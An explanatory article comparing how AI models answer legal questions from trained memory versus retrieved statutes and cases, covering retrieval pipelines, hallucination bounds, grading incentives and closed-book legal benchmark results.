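# Memory or Retrieved Documents: How AI Models Answer Legal Questions, and What Closed-Book Tests Miss

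## Two sources for a legal answer, and three ways to test it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything before it. Lawyers, students and tenants now put legal questions to such models, through general chatbots or through research products that legal publishers sell. An answer can draw on two sources. One is parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its weights alone, without any document. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The other source is a set of statutes, cases or commentaries that a search system fetches when someone asks the question and gives to the model before it answers. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

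Many legal benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, require models to answer without any documents. Many of the tools in use search for documents before answering, so a score from one setting may not apply to the other.

### How law gets into the weights

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. This text includes law. Few developers publish their training data, but *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection that gives an idea of what such data contains. It includes 40 million pages of US court decisions from the last 365 years, a set of 900,000 cases from 479 courts, and regulatory documents from federal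 agencies. A model that has learned to continue the words "the landlord shall return the deposit within" has, in a loose sense, learned a rule of law, though it has no statute book in which to look the rule up.

How well a model remembers a fact depends heavily on how often its training text repeated it. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied small models whose whole training text is public, and counted the documents that contained the answer to each test question. Answering from memory, models of about two billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five. Models a quarter of that size got almost nothing right, however often the answer appeared. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added invented facts to the training text of still smaller models. Recall rose steeply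 over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

Neither experiment used legal questions, and commercial models are far larger, so the thresholds do not carry over. Models probably still recall a fact better when more of their training text mentions it, which is a problem for law because a state's deadline for returning a deposit appears on far fewer web pages than a landmark constitutional decision. Training also stops at some date, so it misses later changes in the law. And a collection that spans 365 years holds many decisions that later courts have overruled, but a model can learn that a decision was overruled only if enough of the later text mentions it.

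### Fetching documents when the question arrives

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of up to 100 words, and called the index "non-parametric memory". Replacing the index with a newer one updated what the system could answer without retraining.

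The parts have changed since then much more than the outline. Software first splits the documents into passages, often called chunks, that are short enough to search and to fit in a prompt. Legislation is already divided into sections. In *Open French Law RAG*, a case study from Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti split 841,761 French provisions in force into only 965,129 passages, because most provisions fitted whole. Long judgments are harder to split. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, warn that fixed-length windows can cut long documents in the middle of an argument. In a judgment, a rule may end up in one passage and its exception in the next.

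Then comes the search. Keyword search mostly uses a formula called BM25, which Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, set out in this form:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (c + 1) / [ f(t) + c × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg) ]

The sum runs over every word t that the query and the passage share. f(t) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, L_avg is the average length, and c and b are constants the designer picks. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few passages contain, so "escrow" counts for more than "shall". A word's tenth occurrence adds less to the score than its second, and a passage doesn't score higher just because it is long. BM25 is good at finding section numbers and party names, but it can miss a passage about a "lessor" when the query has "landlord".

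Embedding search covers that gap. A separate neural network turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in advance, then turns the question into a vector and ranks the passages by how closely their vectors align with the question's.

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. *GPBam* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 81 German public-law examination cases, describes a typical design for searching 113,362 federal and Bavarian provisions. A model first rewrites the case as three to five short legal questions or concepts, and both searches rank passages for each one. A passage at rank r on a list scores 1/(60 + r), and its scores from the two lists are added. A passage that comes tenth on both lists scores 2/70, about 0.029, so it ranks above a passage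 that comes first on one list and is missing from the other (1/61, about 0.016). The same formula merges the results across the rewritten questions. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and the candidates together and reorders them. The top k passages then go into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. In GPBam k is ten by default, while the French system used four.

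A model can still draw on its memory when it is given retrieved documents. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved passage contained it. In the French case study, 14 of 40 answers written with retrieved excerpts mentioned sources that were not among the excerpts. Gu and colleagues found that even with the answer passage in the prompt, models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in their training data. Su, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attribute this mixing to how the network handles the two sources. Facts from training are stored mostly in one type of layer, while text in the prompt affects the answer only through calculations made anew each time, and a model may not follow the text when the two conflict.

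In the pipelines described so far, the designer fixes the order of the steps. A retrieval agent is a model that decides when to search, what to search for and what to read. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two by who makes these decisions, so a system that always runs five searches in a set order is still a pipeline. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 413 US legal research questions and five tools, which let them search the web, search case law, fetch and parse pages, query the documents they had saved, and submit an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 12 turns and 29 tool calls per question, and Kimi K2.6 averaged about 100 turns and 112 calls. Unlike a single-pass pipeline, an agent can recover from a bad first query, and it can look up a later case when it finds a reference to one.

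### What makes a passage the right authority

Search ranks text by how closely it resembles the query, but the legal weight of a text depends on who issued it and which jurisdiction's law applies. A statute is a rule enacted by a legislature. A precedent is a past court decision that later courts use to settle similar cases. Authority is binding if the court must follow it, as a trial court must follow its own state's statutes and the decisions of the courts above it. Authority is persuasive if the court may consider it but is free to disagree, as is usually the case with a decision from another state. Jurisdiction here means the state, country or court system whose law governs the dispute.

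Legal systems differ in how much they rely on codes and past decisions. Mukk and colleagues chose French law partly because codes carry most of its rules and past decisions do not bind later courts, whereas an American question may depend on a long line of cases. Codified law may also be split between federal and state levels. In GPBam, 38.7% of the provisions cited in the reference solutions are state law, so a search of federal law alone could reach at most 54.2% retrieval recall (the share of the needed authorities that a search returns).

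The correct answer depends on the date as well as the place. A rule is still good law if no court has overruled it and no legislature has repealed or replaced it. The law that applies to a case is the text as it stood on the date that governs the case, which may be years ago. Legal Research Bench attaches an "as of" date to questions whose answers could change. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, that applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions. The answer linked to a real decision that no court had overturned, but it relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

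### Three test conditions

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering" in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They compared it to an exam for which the student must memorise everything beforehand, and distinguished it from an open-book exam and from reading comprehension, where the examiner supplies the text that contains the answer. Legal researchers now use all three conditions, under various names. The third is often called "oracle" or "gold-cited". *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions on statutes, calls the three conditions zero-shot, retrieve and full context.

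| Test | What the model gets besides the question | Where a wrong answer can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | No documents and no search tool | Missing or false memory; faulty reasoning |
| Open-book | Documents that a search has found | Gaps in the collection; poor search; misreading; faulty reasoning |
| Gold-context | The authorities on which the reference answer relies | Misreading; faulty reasoning; gaps in the reference list |

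A clean comparison changes only the documents and keeps the question, model, instructions and marking the same. The closed-book test provides no documents, so a gap between two models must come from memory or reasoning. The open-book test fixes the collection and the search tools. Its score reflects the whole combination, so the same model might do better with a better index. The gold-context test gives the model the relevant documents directly. The difference between its score and the open-book score is an estimate of how much imperfect search lowers the result.

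Actual experiments are less tidy. GPBam's instructions for the retrieval condition also warn the model that the selection is incomplete and partly irrelevant, and Al Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may account for some of any difference in score. Their oracle supplied only 91% of the cited provisions. A gold-context test also leaves out identifying the controlling authorities, which is often the longest part of legal research, so it is a poor predictor of how a product will perform. The same model's scores can also differ between conditions. They differed widely in Legal Research Bench but hardly at all on the Polish questions in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026).

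### Right answers and supported answers

An answer is correct if it states the law accurately. It is grounded if the documents cited or supplied support it. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded. "Yes" with no citation is correct but ungrounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision on police warnings to suspects, is correct but misgrounded.

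A fabricated citation refers to a case or provision that does not exist, so looking up the name exposes it. A misgrounded citation refers to a real authority that does not support the claim. It is harder to catch because somebody has to read the source.

Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists do. If a tool retrieves a passage from the wrong jurisdiction and reports it faithfully, they call the answer misgrounded, while computer scientists would call it grounded but wrong. The looser sense is more useful for diagnosing errors because it separates cases where the model misreports its source from cases where the search retrieves the wrong source.

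Studies differ on what counts as a correct answer. Magesh and colleagues count an incomplete answer as correct if nothing in it is false. Drozdov and colleagues would fail the same answer, because their all-pass score is the share of answers that meet every required criterion. False-premise questions assume something untrue about the law, which a good answer must correct. One commercial tool was given a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the same-sex marriage decision. The tool didn't correct the mistake and added false details about the case.

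### One question through all three tests

The following case, including its states and statutes, is invented. A tenant in the state of Arden returns the keys on 1 June and asks how long the landlord has to return the deposit. Section 12 of the Arden Tenancy Act requires a "lessor" to refund the "security" within 21 days after the tenant gives up possession. In neighbouring Belmar, section 40 of the Belmar Tenancy Act gives a "landlord" 30 days to return the "deposit".

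In the closed-book test, the model gets only the question. It answers, "In Arden, your landlord has 21 days." This is right but ungrounded. The tenant has no source to show the landlord, and the tester cannot tell whether the model had learned section 12 or had produced a number that is common in such laws. If it had also cited "section 88 of the Arden Housing Code", a code that does not exist, the deadline would still be right but the citation would be fabricated.

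In the open-book test, a pipeline searches the statutes of every state. Keyword search ranks Belmar's section first because it shares the words "landlord", "return" and "deposit" with the question. Embedding search barely separates the two provisions because their meanings are nearly the same. If k is one, only Belmar's section reaches the prompt, and the model answers, "Your landlord has 30 days (Belmar Tenancy Act, section 40)." The answer is grounded, since the passage supports every word about the deadline, but it is wrong because Belmar's statute does not bind a landlord in Arden. The same model that passed the closed-book test now gives the tenant a date nine days too late. A larger k might also have retrieved section 12, and labeling each passage with its state's name, as GPBam's pipeline does, would at least give the model the information needed to detect the mismatch. An agent could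 search again with "Arden" in the query.

In the gold-context test, the tester gives the model section 12, and the model answers, "Your landlord has 21 days from the day you gave up possession, so until 22 June (Arden Tenancy Act, section 12)." This is right and grounded. The model can apply the provision once it has it, so the open-book failure came from the search, at least for this question. The model could still make a mistake with the right section in front of it. If the lease ran until 30 June, for example, it would have to count the 21 days from when the tenant gave up possession, not from when the lease ended.

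## What theory predicts about memory and retrieval

In the Arden example, the model answered correctly from memory and wrongly after a search. Only experiments can show how often each happens, but fairly simple mathematics shows what those frequencies depend on.

### Why models err on rarely stated facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often a certain kind of language model makes false statements. The result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule or from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover facts such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follows from the rules of arithmetic.

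The limit applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up in real text with that same probability, on average. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it towards calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a badly calibrated model could predict text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

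No collection of text contains every true statement of a given type, so the next document from the same source may state a fact that the collection lacks. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how likely that is: it is roughly the share of statements in the collection that appear exactly once. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about that much probability in total. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training collections:

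rate of false statements ≥ S − M − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

S is the share of statements that appear exactly once, M measures how far the model is from calibration, F is the number of true statements of this type, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such statement, that all of them are true, and that the documents are drawn independently from a world that doesn't change. It also assumes that nothing in the training text indicates which unseen statements are likelier than others, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier. Errors in the training text, for example, would probably lead to more false statements.

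Suppose the training text contains 100,000 statements of what particular courts held, one per document, and 20,000 of them appear only once. S is then 0.20. Subtracting the last term, 7/√100,000 or about 0.022, leaves 0.178, or 17.8%. If there are a million plausible false holdings for every true one, the F/H term subtracts another 0.03 percentage points. So at least about 17.8% of the holdings a well-calibrated model states would be wrong. This is the error rate across all the holdings it states, not the rate for the 20,000 it saw only once.

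The corrections can also be large enough to make the bound uninformative. With only 1,000 false holdings for each true one, the F/H term is 0.30 and the formula predicts nothing. For the same reason, it predicts nothing about whether an appeal court affirmed or reversed, where there is one wrong answer for each right one. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of the same framework, points out that unless unseen facts are assumed to be equally probable, the correction grows with the size of the training text until the bound is uninformative.

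Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their proof turns any text generator into a classifier, which labels an answer valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The generator's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, less some corrections, so where the training text gives no way to tell true from false, the generator must err. For arbitrary facts the bound becomes:

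error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ is miscalibration. This version needs much more data to give a useful bound. If s is 0.20, the logarithmic term at N = 100,000 is about 0.33, which is larger than s itself. At 10 million examples with the same s, the term is about 0.04, which leaves 16% before the other two corrections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about s plus 13/√N, or 20.4% at 10 million examples, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to s.

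### Which parts of the law are rare

Lower-court decisions fit the theory well. A trial court's ruling on a motion may appear in only one or two databases, since later courts need not follow it and few cite it. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training. A model could not work out the parties' names, the docket number or the outcome from the rest of its training text.

A much-cited code section is different because judgments, textbooks and law firms' websites all repeat it. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that tend to appear more than once, and the best models of 2026 almost never invent statute sections. The contrast with lower-court cases is inferred from how courts cite, not from a count of training text. It applies less to the rule a lower court used than to the details of the case, because a model that knows the binding precedent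 can often guess the rule.

In practice, even models much larger than those Gu and colleagues tested have trouble with facts that appear far more than once in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training text of several open models for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on those with 10,000. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not inherently harder. The team also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents, which suggests that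 the repetition had caused the higher accuracy.

From these trends they estimated that a model would need around a quintillion parameters to match people on rare facts. More recent work suggests that the problem lies more in recall than in storage. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions about it. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. But Gemini 3 Pro recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from little-read pages, compared with 84.6% of those from popular pages. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

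They also found that models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the source gave the information. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. A lawyer who wants authority for a rule often asks such a reversed question, because a judgment names the case first and states the holding later. Reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, so a closed-book test with answer options could miss this weakness. Developers also tend to include all of Wikipedia in training data, so the storage figures may be lower for unreported judgments.

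Developers can partly make up for rarity. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a set of documents in many ways, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. The trained model correctly answered 66% of a set of obscure questions, compared with 16% after training that simply repeated the documents. The original model also scored 66% when it was given the documents. Recall dropped when the researchers added more documents, though changes to the training recovered much of the loss. On questions about company filings, many of which need calculation or reasoning, the trained model scored about 26%, while the original model scored 44% when it was given the filings.

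Questions with several answers are harder still, and many legal questions are like this, such as a request for every exception to a rule. On the list questions in *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), the best model without extended reasoning scored below 37%, on a measure that penalises both omissions and false entries. Supplying the source page greatly improved every model's score.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

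A model could avoid many of these errors by saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

A model might know the answers to 60 of 100 legal questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, its expected score is 70, with 30 wrong answers. If it abstains, it scores 60 with no wrong answers. A leaderboard would rank the model higher if it guessed, although most people who need legal advice would be better off if it abstained.

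They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the deduction is three points, so the guesser's expected score falls to 70 − 90 = −20, while the abstainer's stays at 60. The argument applies equally to systems that search, because right-or-wrong grading still makes guessing the better choice when a search finds nothing useful.

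### When retrieval improves on memory

No similar bound makes errors unavoidable when a model describes a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala note that a system could, in principle, check each statement against the document and discard those that fail. However, the document itself may be the wrong one.

In a simple model, accuracy with retrieval is r × a1 + (1 − r) × a0, where r is the chance that the search supplies the right authority, a1 is the accuracy of the answers when it does, and a0 is their accuracy when the passages are wrong or irrelevant. Retrieval helps only if this is greater than m, the closed-book accuracy. If r = 0.6, a1 = 0.9 and a0 = 0.4, accuracy with retrieval is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70, so retrieval would help an AI model that scores 0.65 from memory but hurt one that scores 0.75.

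To find the break-even point, set the two sides equal and collect the terms in r, which gives r × (a1 − a0) = m − a0. As long as a1 is larger than a0, retrieval helps when

r > (m − a0) / (a1 − a0)

In the example, retrieval helps the weaker model only if the search finds the right authority more than 50% of the time, and the stronger model only if it does so more than 70% of the time. A model with a better memory therefore needs a better search engine to benefit from retrieval, unless it is also better at using good passages or ignoring bad ones. If a model could ignore bad passages completely, a0 would equal m, and any search that sometimes succeeded would help.

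In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) report figures that can be used in this formula. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions, with a model's help, about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered the questions with no text, with the two relevant acts, and with versions of the acts altered to mislead, for example by changing a date or the scope of an exception. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that looked misleading. The last column below applies the break-even formula to the models' scores.

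| Model | No text (m) | Right text (a1) | Misleading text (a0) | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 0.68 |

These are close to worst-case values of a0. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered text led three of the models to wrong answers. Ordinary search errors should do less harm, though even irrelevant text can do some. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an experiment on six models in which, in over 60% of cases, an unrelated passage made them drop an answer they otherwise got right.

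The formula simplifies by treating a search as either a success or a failure. A legal question may need four authorities, and the search may return three of them along with a repealed one. Such mixed results can lower accuracy: when Molfetta and colleagues altered only a fifth of the text, GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7%, well below its score from memory. The formula also uses averages, although m varies a great deal between questions. With a1 and a0 as in the example, searching would raise accuracy for obscure decisions with an m of 0.45 at any r above 0.1, but famous ones with an m of 0.85 would need an r above 0.9. Finally, the formula measures only correctness, so it leaves out the benefit of a source that the reader can check.

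### When memory and the document disagree

The value of a0 depends largely on what a model does when a document contradicts its memory. The 2025 survey *Conflicts in Texts* describes some studies in which models still answer from memory and others in which they follow the document.

Jeripity Venkata attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how researchers set up the conflict. He asked five models questions about facts such as who directed a film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and all five models resisted more on well-known facts. Instructions had an even larger effect. The models almost always followed the false sentence when told to use only the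 document, and still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

Whether a model relies on memory or on the text it is given also depends on the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on false statements about capital cities. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, and a fluent passage supporting the false claim made every model more likely to accept it. But rewording the question alone could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Retrieved statutes and judgments are fluent and sound authoritative, so these results suggest that models will usually follow them.

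Whether a model should trust the retrieved text over its memory depends on the case. Suppose Arden's legislature shortened the deposit deadline from 21 days to 14 after the model's training ended. If the model retrieves the new section 12 but still answers "21 days", it should have followed the document. If the search returns Belmar's statute instead and the model answers "30 days", its mistake was to rely on that document. Telling the model to always trust the retrieved text would fix the first error but not the second. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly finds that pushing models to rely more on the supplied text helps on some general tasks and hurts on others.

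*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that models resisted contrary context most on facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. If the same holds for statutes, models will resist new text most where the law changes most often. *Task Matters* warns that a model used as a grader may also be biased by its own memory, so a grader that remembers the 21-day rule could mark "14 days" as wrong.

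### What the theory leaves open

These results don't give an error rate for any product people can use today. The rare-fact bound applies to calibrated models, and companies train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this further training and less so afterward. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for the pretrained model. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Researchers would have to measure how far the error rate of a model trained to abstain falls below the bound, and how many questions the model refuses that it could have answered correctly.

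Outsiders can't calculate the bound for case law because they can't count the decisions in unpublished training text. The four quantities in the retrieval formula have to be measured in tests, because they change with the model, the collection, the search engine and the type of question.

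## Why closed-book tests are used and what they have found

A closed-book test directly measures m, the term in the retrieval formula for a model's accuracy when it answers from memory. Researchers also have practical reasons, some better than others, for leaving documents out.

### Reasons for leaving the documents out

When AI models answer without a search engine, a difference between their scores should come from the models themselves. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 AI systems on German law this way, with retrieval and tools switched off. The benchmark has 596 exam cases and 531 short questions. In an exam case, the system reads a set of facts and writes a legal opinion that identifies the governing provision, defines its requirements, applies them to the facts and reaches a conclusion. An AI grader compares the opinion with an expert's solution and awards up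 to 100 points, with 50 needed to pass. On cases from a journal for law students, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 61.8 points and passed 83% of the time, while Llama 4 averaged 36.1 and passed 4% of the time.

The isolation isn't complete, because Nagl and colleagues reached every system through a provider's interface, and they acknowledge that a provider could add instructions or hidden retrieval. The journal's cases are also public, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. A tester can rule out hidden retrieval by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own computer.

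Even perfect isolation from outside documents would not separate memory from reasoning. The open-weight systems in BenGER often wrote well-organised opinions based on the wrong provisions, and the test can't show whether they would have done better if given the right ones. Memory may account for much of the score. Across 32 models that Al Zubaer and colleagues tested without retrieval, the ability to recite statutes correlated with the quality of exam essays at 0.92, though stronger models could be better at both.

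Closed-book tests are also easier to set up and repeat, because nobody has to build an index and there are no search results to change between runs. Marking the answers takes just as much work, though. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, collected 11,055 free-text answers from 15 models. That was too many for lawyers to mark, so the researchers relied mainly on AI graders and had a legal team check 323 of the ratings.

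Closed-book tests also avoid the cost of licensed databases, which makes them attractive to university teams. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) write in *Who Checks the Citations?* that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query. But somebody still has to check the cases a model cites, and free databases have gaps. When Liu and colleagues tested AI systems as citation checkers, 132 genuine citations returned no result in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. One checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false.

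Manrique and colleagues excluded web access to make the comparison between models fair, since a model that looks up live sources has an advantage over one that answers from memory. Giving every model the same documents would also remove that advantage. Fair comparisons with people are harder. In BenGER, the human participants, most of them law students, had two hours for each of 15 new cases and could use statutes, legal databases and the internet. They averaged 50.0 points without AI help, while Claude Opus 4.7, which had none of those sources, averaged 69.3.

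Some people use models in closed-book conditions, for example through a chatbot that doesn't search or on a firm's own computers with no document collection attached. A closed-book test no longer matches how they use the model once they turn on web search or upload a document such as a lease.

The best reason to run a closed-book test is as a control, to measure how much documents improve a model's answers. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on obscure questions, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 7% from memory and 66% with the source documents, so the documents accounted for most of its score. If it had scored 60% from memory, the same 66% would have meant that the documents added little. This comparison requires researchers to run the same questions with documents too, which neither BenGER nor the Colombian study did.

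### What the models of 2023 knew

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran an early large closed-book test of American case law in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They asked 14 types of question about these cases, sending more than 800,000 queries in total to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

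The easiest questions were whether a case existed, which court decided it, what its citation was and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones required giving a quotation, naming an authority the court had cited, giving the year a later court overruled the case, or saying whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision. The hardest required saying whether two cases agreed, or stating a case's facts, procedural posture, later history, core legal question or central holding.

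For nine of the question types, the researchers checked the models' answers against databases and found false statements between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. For the other five, they asked each question twice and counted an error only if the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses any mistake that a model repeats, so it gives a minimum error rate.

| GPT-4's error rate by question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
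|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Name an authority the case cites | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| What is the central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Across all the models and questions with known answers, errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. The top row of the table exaggerates the difference, because the citation in the question reveals which series of law reports published the case. The Supreme Court has its own series, while 13 appeals courts share another and 94 district courts share a third, so the lower the court, the less likely a guess is to be right. GPT-4 did little better than a coin toss on whether a court had affirmed or reversed, and was wrong about 45% of Supreme Court decisions and 50% of appeals court decisions.

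Prominence also mattered among Supreme Court cases. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by how central they are in the network of citations between them. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply for cases above the 90th percentile. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest. These results are roughly what the theory of rare facts predicts, although the researchers did not count how often each case appeared in the training text.

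The error rates also depend on how often a model declines to answer. GPT-4 gave a false quotation for 63.7% of appeals court cases when the prompt included three sample questions and answers, and for 0.1% when it didn't. Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as error-free, so the lower rate probably means GPT-4 declined far more often without the samples.

The tests also included questions with false premises. Some asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, and others asked when the Supreme Court had overruled a case it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and the false overruling in 53%, while PaLM 2 accepted almost all of both. Llama 2 accepted almost none, but only because it tended to deny that real cases and judges existed. With sample questions in the prompt, it denied the existence of every real case in the test.

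Bar exam results from the same period were much more favourable. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam that many US states use, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez disputed the percentile in 2024 because it relied on a comparison with a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, his estimates were the 42nd and 15th percentiles, respectively.

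Martínez also questioned the score itself. The multiple-choice result held up when the test was repeated, but the essay grading had several methodological problems. Whatever the right score, a model can pass the bar exam and still fail Dahl and colleagues' test, because the exam mostly covers rules that every law school teaches, while their sample was largely cases few lawyers have read.

### Recent results from Colombia and Japan

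Manrique and colleagues published their Colombian benchmark in October 2026. It has 1,042 questions in ten areas of law. Of these, 305 are multiple-choice, 682 need a short written answer, and 55 ask for a full analysis of a case. The models had no internet access or tools. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the written answers, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness.

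The second figure, 0.451, looks worse than it is because the score depends mostly on how many factual statements an answer shares with an expert's reference answer. It doesn't mean that 45.1% of the answers were right. The legal team that checked a sample judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while a stricter AI grader judged 8.8% useful. Multiple-choice accuracy predicted the models' ranking on written answers very well (correlation 0.94), but it was a poor guide to how good those answers were.

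The hardest written questions needed little reasoning. Seven of the ten asked for one exact fact, such as the judge who wrote a particular ruling or the article of a 2022 statute that lists a conciliator's duties. Some multiple-choice questions were unfair in a closed-book test because they asked about the contents of an administrative resolution that the prompt didn't include, or about a ruling issued after the models' training ended.

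Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, which is below the best single model's score.

The team also examined 5,140 references to numbered legal provisions. An AI grader classed 53.2% as correct and 45.2% as real provisions that did not support the claim. Only 1.6% did not exist, so for code-based law, checking that a provision exists would catch very few of the errors. The share of correct references varied by model, from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B.

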